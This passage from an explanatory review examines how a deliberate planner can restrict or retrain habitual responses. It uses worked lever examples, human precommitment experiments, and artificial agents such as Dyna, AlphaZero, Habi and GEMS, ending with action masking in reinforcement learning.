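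The planner may also be wrong. Suppose it believes that the food is bad when it is still worth 10. It waits, and the agent gets the food only when the habit takes over. Keeping the lever is then worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2, so removing it loses 1.2, the same amount it would gain if the planner were right. For a single choice, the planner should remove the lever if it is more than 50% sure of its belief. Over many choices it should be surer than that, because once the lever is gone, the agent can no longer press it out of habit and discover the mistake.

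### What the habit learns behind a restriction

The calculations so far hold the cached values fixed, but every press changes them. Consider again the menu of lever A and waiting, now with a learning rate of 0.1, which is slower than the 0.25 in earlier examples. After n presses for bad food, the cached value of lever A is

2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

The habit's value for pressing is 6.25 after six presses and 5.83 after seven, so it takes seven bad presses before the habit favors waiting. Each press loses 4, for a total loss of 28. If the habit has control on 30% of occasions and the planner waits on the rest, the seven presses take about 23 occasions.

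Removing the lever prevents these losses while the restriction lasts. But the cached value stays at 10, as it does under an override, so if the lever comes back a year later, the agent will still make all seven bad presses. A temporary restriction is worth most if the food is likely to recover before the restriction ends, or if the agent will not meet the lever again.

Whether a permanent restriction is worthwhile also depends on how many times the agent will face the lever. Suppose the restriction loses the agent 0.5 on every occasion. On the first occasion it prevents an expected loss of 1.2, so it is a net gain. But lapses can lose the agent at most 28 in total, while the restriction's losses reach 28 after 56 occasions and keep growing. An agent that will face the lever more than 56 times, and discounts little, should let the habit learn.

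The losses from overriding the habit also add up if the planner never lapses but incurs a control cost. With κ = 0.25, it loses 1 each time it waits, so after 28 occasions it has lost as much as it would have by deliberately pressing seven times at the start. If it expects to face the lever many more times, it loses less by giving in at first.

If an agent's only problem is random lapses, deliberate presses just make it take the losses earlier. Retraining helps this agent only if practice causes a smaller loss than a real lapse, as with the imagined presses in Dyna.

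This reverses if habits are the value-free responses that Miller and colleagues describe. Removing the lever would then retrain the agent, because it would wait each time and form a habit of waiting. If the strength of pressing starts near 1 and changes at the same rate of 0.1, seven forced waits make waiting the stronger response. This assumes that what the agent learns without the lever carries over when the lever returns. A planner that doesn't know which kind of habit it has can't predict whether removing an action will break the habit or preserve it.

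Learning also changes how the two interventions compare. The next table compares the gain on a single choice under random lapses with the total loss before the habit comes to favor waiting. It leaves out discounting and any loss from imposing the restriction.

| Restriction | Gain on a single choice | Total loss while the habit learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| Remove lever A | −2.1 | 22 |
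| Remove lever B | 0 | 28 |
| Remove both | 1.2 | 0 |

When every action is available, the agent first presses lever A three times out of habit. Lever A's cached value is then 7.8, just below lever B's 8, so the agent presses lever B at the next lapse. By the time waiting has the highest cached value, the agent has pressed lever A seven times and lever B twice, and has lost 7 × 4 + 2 × 11 = 50.

Removing lever B helps after all, because the agent would later have pulled it out of habit. Removing only lever A, which was harmful for a single choice, helps in the long run. Without lever A, the agent loses 22 in its first two lapses, both at lever B, and nothing after that. With both levers in place, it would have lost 12 by the third lapse and 23 by the fourth. A habit changes faster after a very bad outcome than after a mildly bad one, so keeping the less harmful lever also makes the habit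 take more lapses to unlearn.

### Do people pay to restrict themselves?

Some people restrict their later choices, but many decline to if it costs them even a little money. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Marco Casari in which people chose between $100 and a later payment of $110. Sixty-five percent reversed their choice when both payments moved further into the future. Casari then offered these people the chance to bind themselves to the later payment. When binding was free, 61.5% accepted, but only 17.9% did when it reduced the payment by $2.

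Field studies show a similar range. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered people a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or until the balance reached a chosen amount. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, but 28.8% of them took it. When employees were offered a retirement plan that committed part of their future pay raises to savings, 78% joined. None of these figures shows whether people restricted themselves because they feared a lapse, wanted to avoid the effort of resisting or had some other reason.

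Laboratory experiments can compare commitment with other forms of self-control more directly. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) reports data from 58 men in a behavioral study and 20 more in a brain scanner. The rewards were erotic pictures, which each man had rated beforehand. On every trial, he could see a less attractive picture immediately or a more attractive one after about 4, 7 or 10 seconds. All trials lasted 19 seconds, so choosing the immediate picture saved no time.

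Each man completed 42 trials in each of four conditions. In the willpower condition, the lesser picture stayed available throughout the delay, and he had to resist it until the better one arrived. In the opt-out condition, he first said which picture he wanted, but could still change his mind while he waited. In the choice condition, his first choice was final. In the precommitment condition, he could remove the lesser picture before the delay began; otherwise it stayed available, as in the willpower condition.

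Men in both studies got the better picture more often with precommitment than in the willpower or opt-out conditions, and the differences were highly significant. Precommitment also beat the simple final choice in the larger study, but not significantly in the smaller one. Waiting was equally binding under precommitment and the final choice, but the final choice offered the lesser picture immediately, so the men had to decide while the temptation was already available.

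The men who gave in most often in the willpower condition benefited most from precommitment, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.50. These figures probably overstate the relationship. Crockett and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing precommitment with the average of the other three conditions, including the willpower condition. A man who gave in more often there by chance would look both more impulsive and more helped by precommitment.

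In the scans, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and other regions associated with effortful control were active when the men resisted the available picture. When they chose to precommit, the lateral frontopolar cortex, near the front of the brain, was active and became more strongly coupled with some of the regions active during resistance. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the frontopolar region guides the decision to commit, using information about the likely strength of willpower. A self-reflective planner would need a similar mechanism, but the scans do not show what the men expected themselves to do.

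*Conquering the inner couch potato* (Studer, Koch and colleagues, 2018) adapted the experiment to physical effort and tested whether people commit because they expect to fail. The rewards were again pictures. Fifty-eight men chose between a lesser picture that took no effort and a better one that took two, four or six hard squeezes of a handgrip. In half the trials, they could remove the effortless option before choosing. A second task replaced the squeezes with a delay.

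| | Effort task | Delay task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of opportunities in which the men precommitted | 52% | 49% |
| Probability of getting the better picture with precommitment on offer | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Probability without it | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Share of standard trials in which they abandoned the better picture | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The men used precommitment about half the time, although they hardly ever abandoned the better picture. If they committed only to prevent such lapses, the gain condition would give them almost no reason to do so. Studer and colleagues propose that an available alternative reduces a person's motivation to work or wait, and that people remove it to restore that motivation. Their model of this idea predicted the men's decisions to precommit more accurately than a model based on expected failures of willpower. The men committed more often the more they valued the better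 picture relative to the lesser one, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish had predicted from simulations.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. Precommitment was free, so a man who had already decided to work for the better picture lost nothing by removing the other. He would then commit most often when his preference was strongest, even if committing gained him nothing. The higher success rates suggest that the restriction did help, but charging a small price for it would have better tested how much the men valued it. The low rate of abandoned choices also does not rule out lapses at the moment of choice, since a man who took the free picture at once may have either preferred it or given in.

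Neither experiment measured habits, because neither included a devaluation test or changed whether an action affected its outcome, the two tests by which Keramati and colleagues define a habit. Participants learned on each trial how long they would have to wait or how hard they would have to squeeze, and no picture in Crockett and colleagues' study appeared twice. The two options also switched sides, so neither button could build up a higher cached value by always producing the lesser picture. A general habit of taking whatever is available could still have played a part, but the experiments are mainly about a known reward that tempts people now, so they provide more evidence about a short-run self than about a habit with outdated values.

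An experiment on habits could use the two levers. Participants would first practice until they pressed both from habit, and the researchers would then make lever A's outcome worse and the other lever's much worse. Participants could then pay to remove lever A or to keep it. Those who expected random lapses would pay to keep it, those who found resisting effortful would pay to remove it, and those for whom deliberating only took a fixed amount of effort would pay for neither. Producing the habits would be the hard part, since researchers have often failed to do this in people by training alone. Requiring very fast responses might bring the habits out, as long as participants still had time to think when deciding whether to pay.

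## Artificial agents built with both controllers

A programmer can remove an action from an artificial agent's habit with a line of code. Whether this helps depends on whether the habit ever determines an action or only provides input to the planner, whether the two controllers estimate the same return, and whether the planner can change what the habit learns or does. For example, if the habit never determines an action, the lapse probability p is zero, and a restriction can only help by avoiding a control cost.

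### Planning that trains the habit

Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is one of the oldest designs with both controllers, and it trains the model-free one on simulated actions. In its usual form, Dyna-Q, the agent records in a model which state and reward followed each real action, then uses the model to simulate actions from states it has visited before. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, describe this as a fixed number of simulated experiences for every real one.

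In Dyna, only the habitual, model-free controller selects actions. The model affects behavior only by updating that controller's cached values. Imagined and real experience use the same rewards and discount factor, so the two parts don't have conflicting objectives.

After the food has spoiled, imagined practice corrects the habit only if the model represents the food separately from the press, so that the food's new value changes the reward predicted for pressing. The simplest version of Dyna-Q records the reward that last followed each action. If the agent discovers the spoiled food away from the lever, the model still predicts 10 for pressing, and a thousand imagined presses would leave the cached value at 10.

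Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* by discarding the planner after training. Their system, Habi, starts from a diffusion planner, which repeatedly refines random noise into a plausible sequence of future states. Such planners perform well but often need more than a tenth of a second per decision, even on a good graphics processor.

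Habi trains a small, fast network to imitate the planner. One encoder compresses the situation and the planner's action into a short code, a second encoder compresses the situation alone, and a decoder turns a code back into an action. Training reduces both the error in reproducing the planner's action and the difference between the two codes, so the second encoder learns to produce a similar code without receiving the planner's action. To act, the agent uses the second encoder and the decoder to generate several candidate actions (five are usually enough), then takes the one that a critic, a network of stored values, rates highest.

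The table compares Habi with Diffusion Veteran, a leading diffusion planner, which Habi copied in the two-dimensional mazes. The tasks come from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which agents learn from recorded data. Lu and colleagues measured speed on a laptop processor.

| Tasks | Score, planner | Score, Habi | Decisions per second, planner | Decisions per second, Habi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running | 83.5 | 89.2 | 7.5 | 1,329.7 |
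| Kitchen tasks | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 385.7 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 83.2 | 80.3 | 0.7 | 908.3 |
| Two-dimensional mazes | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,532.6 |

Habi was about 140 to 1,300 times as fast, and its scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Plain imitation of the planner did worse than Habi in every group of tasks and averaged only 61.0 in the four-legged robot's mazes. The critic's contribution is harder to judge. Removing it lowered the average in those mazes from 80.3 to 65.4, but nearly all of the drop came from one maze, where the score fell from 65.2 to 3.8. In two of the other three mazes, the agent did slightly better without the critic.

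The critic learns from value estimates that come with the diffusion planner, so the habit is trained toward the same rewards as the planner. Training depends almost entirely on the planner, but the habit then acts without it. If the rewards changed after training, Habi would keep acting on outdated values, as an overtrained rat does, because the critic's values are stored too and the planner no longer runs to correct them. Someone would have to run the planner again and retrain the habit.

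### A habit that guides the search

AlphaZero, the program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind introduced in 2017, keeps its planner at run time and uses the habit to make the search manageable. A neural network serves as the habit because it evaluates a board position without looking ahead. It produces a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end.

The planner then explores future positions, using the rules of the game as its model. At each position it follows the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the planner tries the move more often. When the planner reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the outcome instead of playing on to the end, much like a plan-until-habit agent. After many explorations, the program favors the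 move it has explored most.

The search also trains the network, which serves as the habit. Suppose the network gives move X a probability of 0.6 and move Y 0.1, but the search spends 20% of its explorations on X and 70% on Y. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards 0.2 and 0.7, and its outcome estimate towards the actual result of the game. In the lever example, by contrast, overriding the habit of pressing left that habit unchanged.

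AlphaZero's network (the habit) and its search (the planner) are both designed to win the game, and the search chooses the move, so there are no lapses that a commitment could prevent. But the habit can restrict the planner. If the network gives a good move a probability close to zero, the search may hardly explore that move and never discover its value. During training, AlphaZero therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search. MuZero, a later program, also learns the model that it uses for search.

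### Switching between planner and habit

*Curious Meta-Controller* (Hafez, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated robots that alternate between a planner and a habit as they learn to reach for or grasp objects from camera images. The habit has an actor, which proposes an action, and a critic, which stores long-run values. The planner takes a sequence of three actions from the actor, predicts the rewards with a learned model, and adjusts the sequence ten times to bring the predicted total closer to a target. The robot carries out only the first action and then chooses again.

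A measure of learning progress determines which controller acts:

learning progress = model's average error 20 steps ago − its average error now

The planner acts if progress is zero or positive, and the actor acts otherwise. This rule depends on whether the model is improving, not on how accurate it is. If the average error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, the planner acts. If it has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the actor acts, even though the model is far more accurate than in the first case.

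Hafez and colleagues chose the rule partly so that the robot would collect data where its model was failing. For the same reason, they added a curiosity bonus to the habit's reward. The bonus is positive when the model's errors are growing, and it fades over time. The planner doesn't receive the bonus, so the two controllers pursue different returns by design. They still train each other, because the habit's actor supplies the planner's initial plan and the planner's actions enter the memory the habit learns from.

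The gains were largest when the robots received no reward for merely getting closer to the object. On the reaching task, DDPG, a standard model-free algorithm, did not improve when used alone but reached an average reward of 0.69 per episode with the switching system. CACLA, another model-free algorithm, rose from below 0.5 to 0.94. On the grasping task, CACLA rose from below 0 to 0.81, while DDPG reached only 0.22. Each average comes from five runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the planner from the benefit of the switching rule.

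A model can be reliable in one part of a task and poor in another, which the 2019 rule ignores. Hafez, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore judge the model's reliability locally in *Improving robot dual-system motor learning with intrinsically motivated meta-control*. Their agent also trains the habit on imagined experience, as Dyna does, and they report that it grasped better than the methods they compared it with, both in simulation and on a real robot. These scores are outdated as evidence of what robots can do, but the switching rules are still a clear example of engineered arbitration.

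### A penalty for departing from the default

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, derive the division between habit and deliberate control from a preference for simple behavior. Their agent has two neural networks, a control policy and a default policy, and training maximizes

expected reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + departure of the control policy from the default)

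where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both penalties are description lengths: the amount of information needed to specify the default, and the additional amount needed to specify what the agent actually does once the default is known. Noise in the default network's connections limits how much information it can hold. The default learns by imitating the control policy, so it absorbs whatever the agent does most often and ignores details that matter only occasionally.

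In one simulation, a cue showed the agent which of two goals in a grid to walk to. The correct goal was in one corner 90% of the time and in the opposite corner 10%. The trained agent could reach both, but after the researchers disabled the control policy, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal. The penalty for complexity also helped the agent learn new goals faster, which is the main practical reason to include it.

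In the intact agent, the control policy selects every action, and the default policy influences behavior through the penalty. If the control policy always waits at the lever and the default waits with probability q, the departure is log(1/q). With a weight of 0.1, which Moskovitz and colleagues use in most simulations, the penalty is 0.23 when q is 0.1 and 0.46 when q is 0.01. These penalties are substantial in tasks such as theirs, where a correct response often earns 1.

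Moskovitz and colleagues describe this term as a cost of control. It depends on how rarely the default would have taken the chosen action, regardless of what the actions are worth, whereas the control cost in the Fudenberg–Levine model depends on how much present utility the short-run self gives up. The default doesn't estimate returns, so it resembles the value-free habits that Miller, a coauthor of this paper, had proposed earlier. After long practice at a lever, pressing persists even when the reward no longer depends on it, because the default has come to favor pressing and every departure now incurs a larger penalty.

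The control policy is only loosely a planner, because it is a network trained by trial and error and does not search a model. In the two-step task, some settings made the control policy behave like a planner and the default policy like a habit, but most settings the researchers tried produced mixtures of the two.

One result comes close to showing a planner avoiding its own habit. An agent learned to respond to color words printed in colored ink, usually by reading the word. When it had to name the ink color instead, it could first choose between trials where the word conflicted with the color 90% of the time and trials where it did so 10% of the time. It preferred the trials with less conflict. If a conflict incurs a penalty of 0.23 and agreement none, the expected penalty is about 0.21 for the high-conflict trials and 0.02 for the low-conflict ones.

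This resembles a choice between two rooms, one of which triggers a troublesome habit, except that the agent avoids a penalty rather than a lapse. It learned the preference over thousands of trials, without having to predict its habit, and it leaves every response available. Moskovitz and colleagues say their theory has yet to address conflicts of self-control.

### Agents that copy human arbitration

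The systems described so far were built to make better or faster decisions. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes GEMS, a system meant to make characters in a three-dimensional world behave like people, including having bad habits. GEMS uses a language model to decide what a character does next while the character pursues a goal such as preparing dinner.

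The researchers collected 571 everyday habits from psychological studies and datasets, each paired with a cue that triggers it. A language model gives every character some of these habits, with strengths between 0 and 1 that suit the character's personality. When something in the scene matches a habit's cue closely enough, the system retrieves one of the matching habits, favoring strong habits and close matches. Meanwhile, the planner proposes several actions, predicts their consequences with a language model, and scores how well each would serve the goal. It also scores the habitual action.

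An arbiter then computes for each action

drive = w × planner's score + (1 − w) × habit strength

with both scaled from 0 to 1, and the character takes the action with the highest drive. Actions that only the planner proposed have a habit strength of 0. The weight w is a fixed personal preference for planning, reduced when the character is stressed, depleted or mentally loaded.

Suppose the planner scores chopping vegetables at 0.9 and checking the phone at 0.2, but checking the phone is a habit with strength 0.8. At w = 0.7, the drives are 0.63 and 0.38, and the character chops. If stress halves w to 0.35, the drives are about 0.32 and 0.59, and the character checks the phone. The habit wins even though the planner has already scored checking the phone lower, as in the fixed-mixture rule from the two-step task.

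Bao and colleagues built characters that combine habit with planning. When the characters started in a normal state, 41% of their actions were habitual, compared with 53% when they started with high stress, depletion or mental load. Giving planning more weight generally made the characters more efficient, but intermediate weights produced the most human-like results. When 94 participants compared the characters with real human behavior, they picked the character as more human-like 43.4% of the time from written sequences and 46.3% from videos. A rate of 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference.

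A designer who wanted dinner on time would treat the same habits as lapses. GEMS assigns habit strengths in advance to avoid modelling how habits form, so letting the habits learn would not remove them. The character could still avoid lapses by putting the phone out of sight, since a habit needs a cue. A language model might propose this as a step towards dinner, but the planner scores an action only by how well it serves the goal, with no separate term for future lapses.

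Guidi and colleagues copied human arbitration to help a team of simulated drones locate a radio transmitter. Their agents combine model-free and model-based values using a version of Lee and colleagues' reliability rule. The model-based part is Dyna-Q with four imagined steps for every real one, so it seems to update stored values rather than search when the agent chooses.

A Pavlovian term also attracts the drones to openings with a clear view of the transmitter and repels them from areas without satellite positioning. Over 60 simulated runs, the agents with all three components learned fastest. A strong enough attraction could override a better-valued action, as it does when a pigeon pecks even though pecking loses it food. The researchers meant the cues to bias choice, but tested them in a layout where the cues favored the right actions.

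### When the planner is the short-sighted part

The case for restricting a habit depends on the planner having better values. In the Curious Meta-Controller, the planner adds up only three steps of predicted reward and assigns no value to anything later, while the critic learns long-run values with γ = 0.99. If the robot needs more than three steps to reach the object and receives a reward only on arrival, an accurate model predicts zero reward for every plan. The planner then has no basis for improving on the actor's proposal, and any information about later reward comes from the habit.

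Hafez and colleagues set this limit because planning three steps ahead worked much better than planning one, and slightly better than planning four or five. The longer plans probably did worse because the model's errors accumulate.

A small example shows what a restriction would do to such an agent. At a fork, the agent can take a reward of 3 at once or enter a corridor that it can't leave until it reaches a reward of 10 four steps later. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, and a well-practiced habit has learned this value. The planner predicts only three steps ahead, too few to reach the reward, so it values the corridor at 0.

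Suppose the habit determines the action with probability 0.3. The next table compares the planner's estimate of each menu's value with its actual value.

| Menu | Planner's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward and corridor | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6.56 ≈ 4.07 |
| Immediate reward only | 3 | 3 |

The planner estimates that closing the corridor will gain it 0.9, but doing so loses it about 1.07. It makes this mistake even though its model is correct for every step it covers. The opposite restriction, removing the immediate reward, would help because the agent would then always enter the corridor and get 6.56.

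A better solution is to complete the short search with a cached value, as a plan-until-habit agent does. Hafez and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Feinberg and others. After three steps in the corridor, the reward is one step away and the cached value is 9. Discounted over three steps, that is again 6.56, so the planner would no longer close the corridor. But it now depends on the habit for everything beyond the third step, so if the reward at the end lost its value, the planner and the habit would make the same mistake.

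### Action masking

Programmers usually remove an action by masking it. In an agent that chooses by probability, they set the action's probability to zero and scale up the others to sum to one. AlphaZero excludes illegal moves this way. Suppose an agent acting from habit presses lever A with probability 0.6, presses lever B with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. Masking lever A raises lever B to 0.75 and waiting to 0.25, so most of the freed probability goes to the action that was already second most likely.

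In an agent that learns cached values, the mask has to cover the learning rule as well as the choice. Suppose opening a door leads, one step later, to the box where lever A has an outdated cached value of 10 and waiting is worth 6. Q-learning trains the value of opening the door on the highest cached value inside. If the mask applies only to choices, that value is still 10, so opening the door seems to be worth 9. The agent would open the door and then wait for a reward worth 5.4 from where it started, even if it could get 7 by staying outside. More experience does not help, because the agent never presses the lever and so never corrects the 10. If the mask also applies when Q-learning picks the highest value inside, the value of opening the door falls to 5.4. Sarsa avoids the problem because it learns from the action the agent takes.

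A mask, like any restriction, leaves the cached value of the removed action unchanged, whereas the default policy in Moskovitz and colleagues' design would learn to wait. An agent that learns action probabilities directly by trial and error may learn nothing, because if waiting is the only action left, its probability is 1 whatever the network's preferences are, and training has nothing to adjust.

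Dyna can retrain an action's cached value while the action is masked. The agent masks lever A in the real world but can still press it in simulation. If its model includes the spoiled food, a few simulated presses are enough to make the habit favor waiting. The programmer can then remove the mask, and the agent has not eaten any bad food. If the model is wrong, the same procedure would train the habit to avoid a good action.

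In ordinary use, the rules of the task or a programmer's judgement fix the mask. None of these agents has a planner that chooses which actions to remove from its own habit. *PsychoAgent* (August 2026) describes a related feature in a design for language-model agents. An executive controller can revise access to memories when automatic emotional pressure conflicts with its aims, but this restricts memories, not actions. Engineers may have had little need for a planner that restricts its habit, because they can let the planner make the final choice of action, as in AlphaZero, or let it retrain the habit. Such a planner would be most useful in an agent that must often act before it has time to plan and cannot safely correct a mistake through practice.
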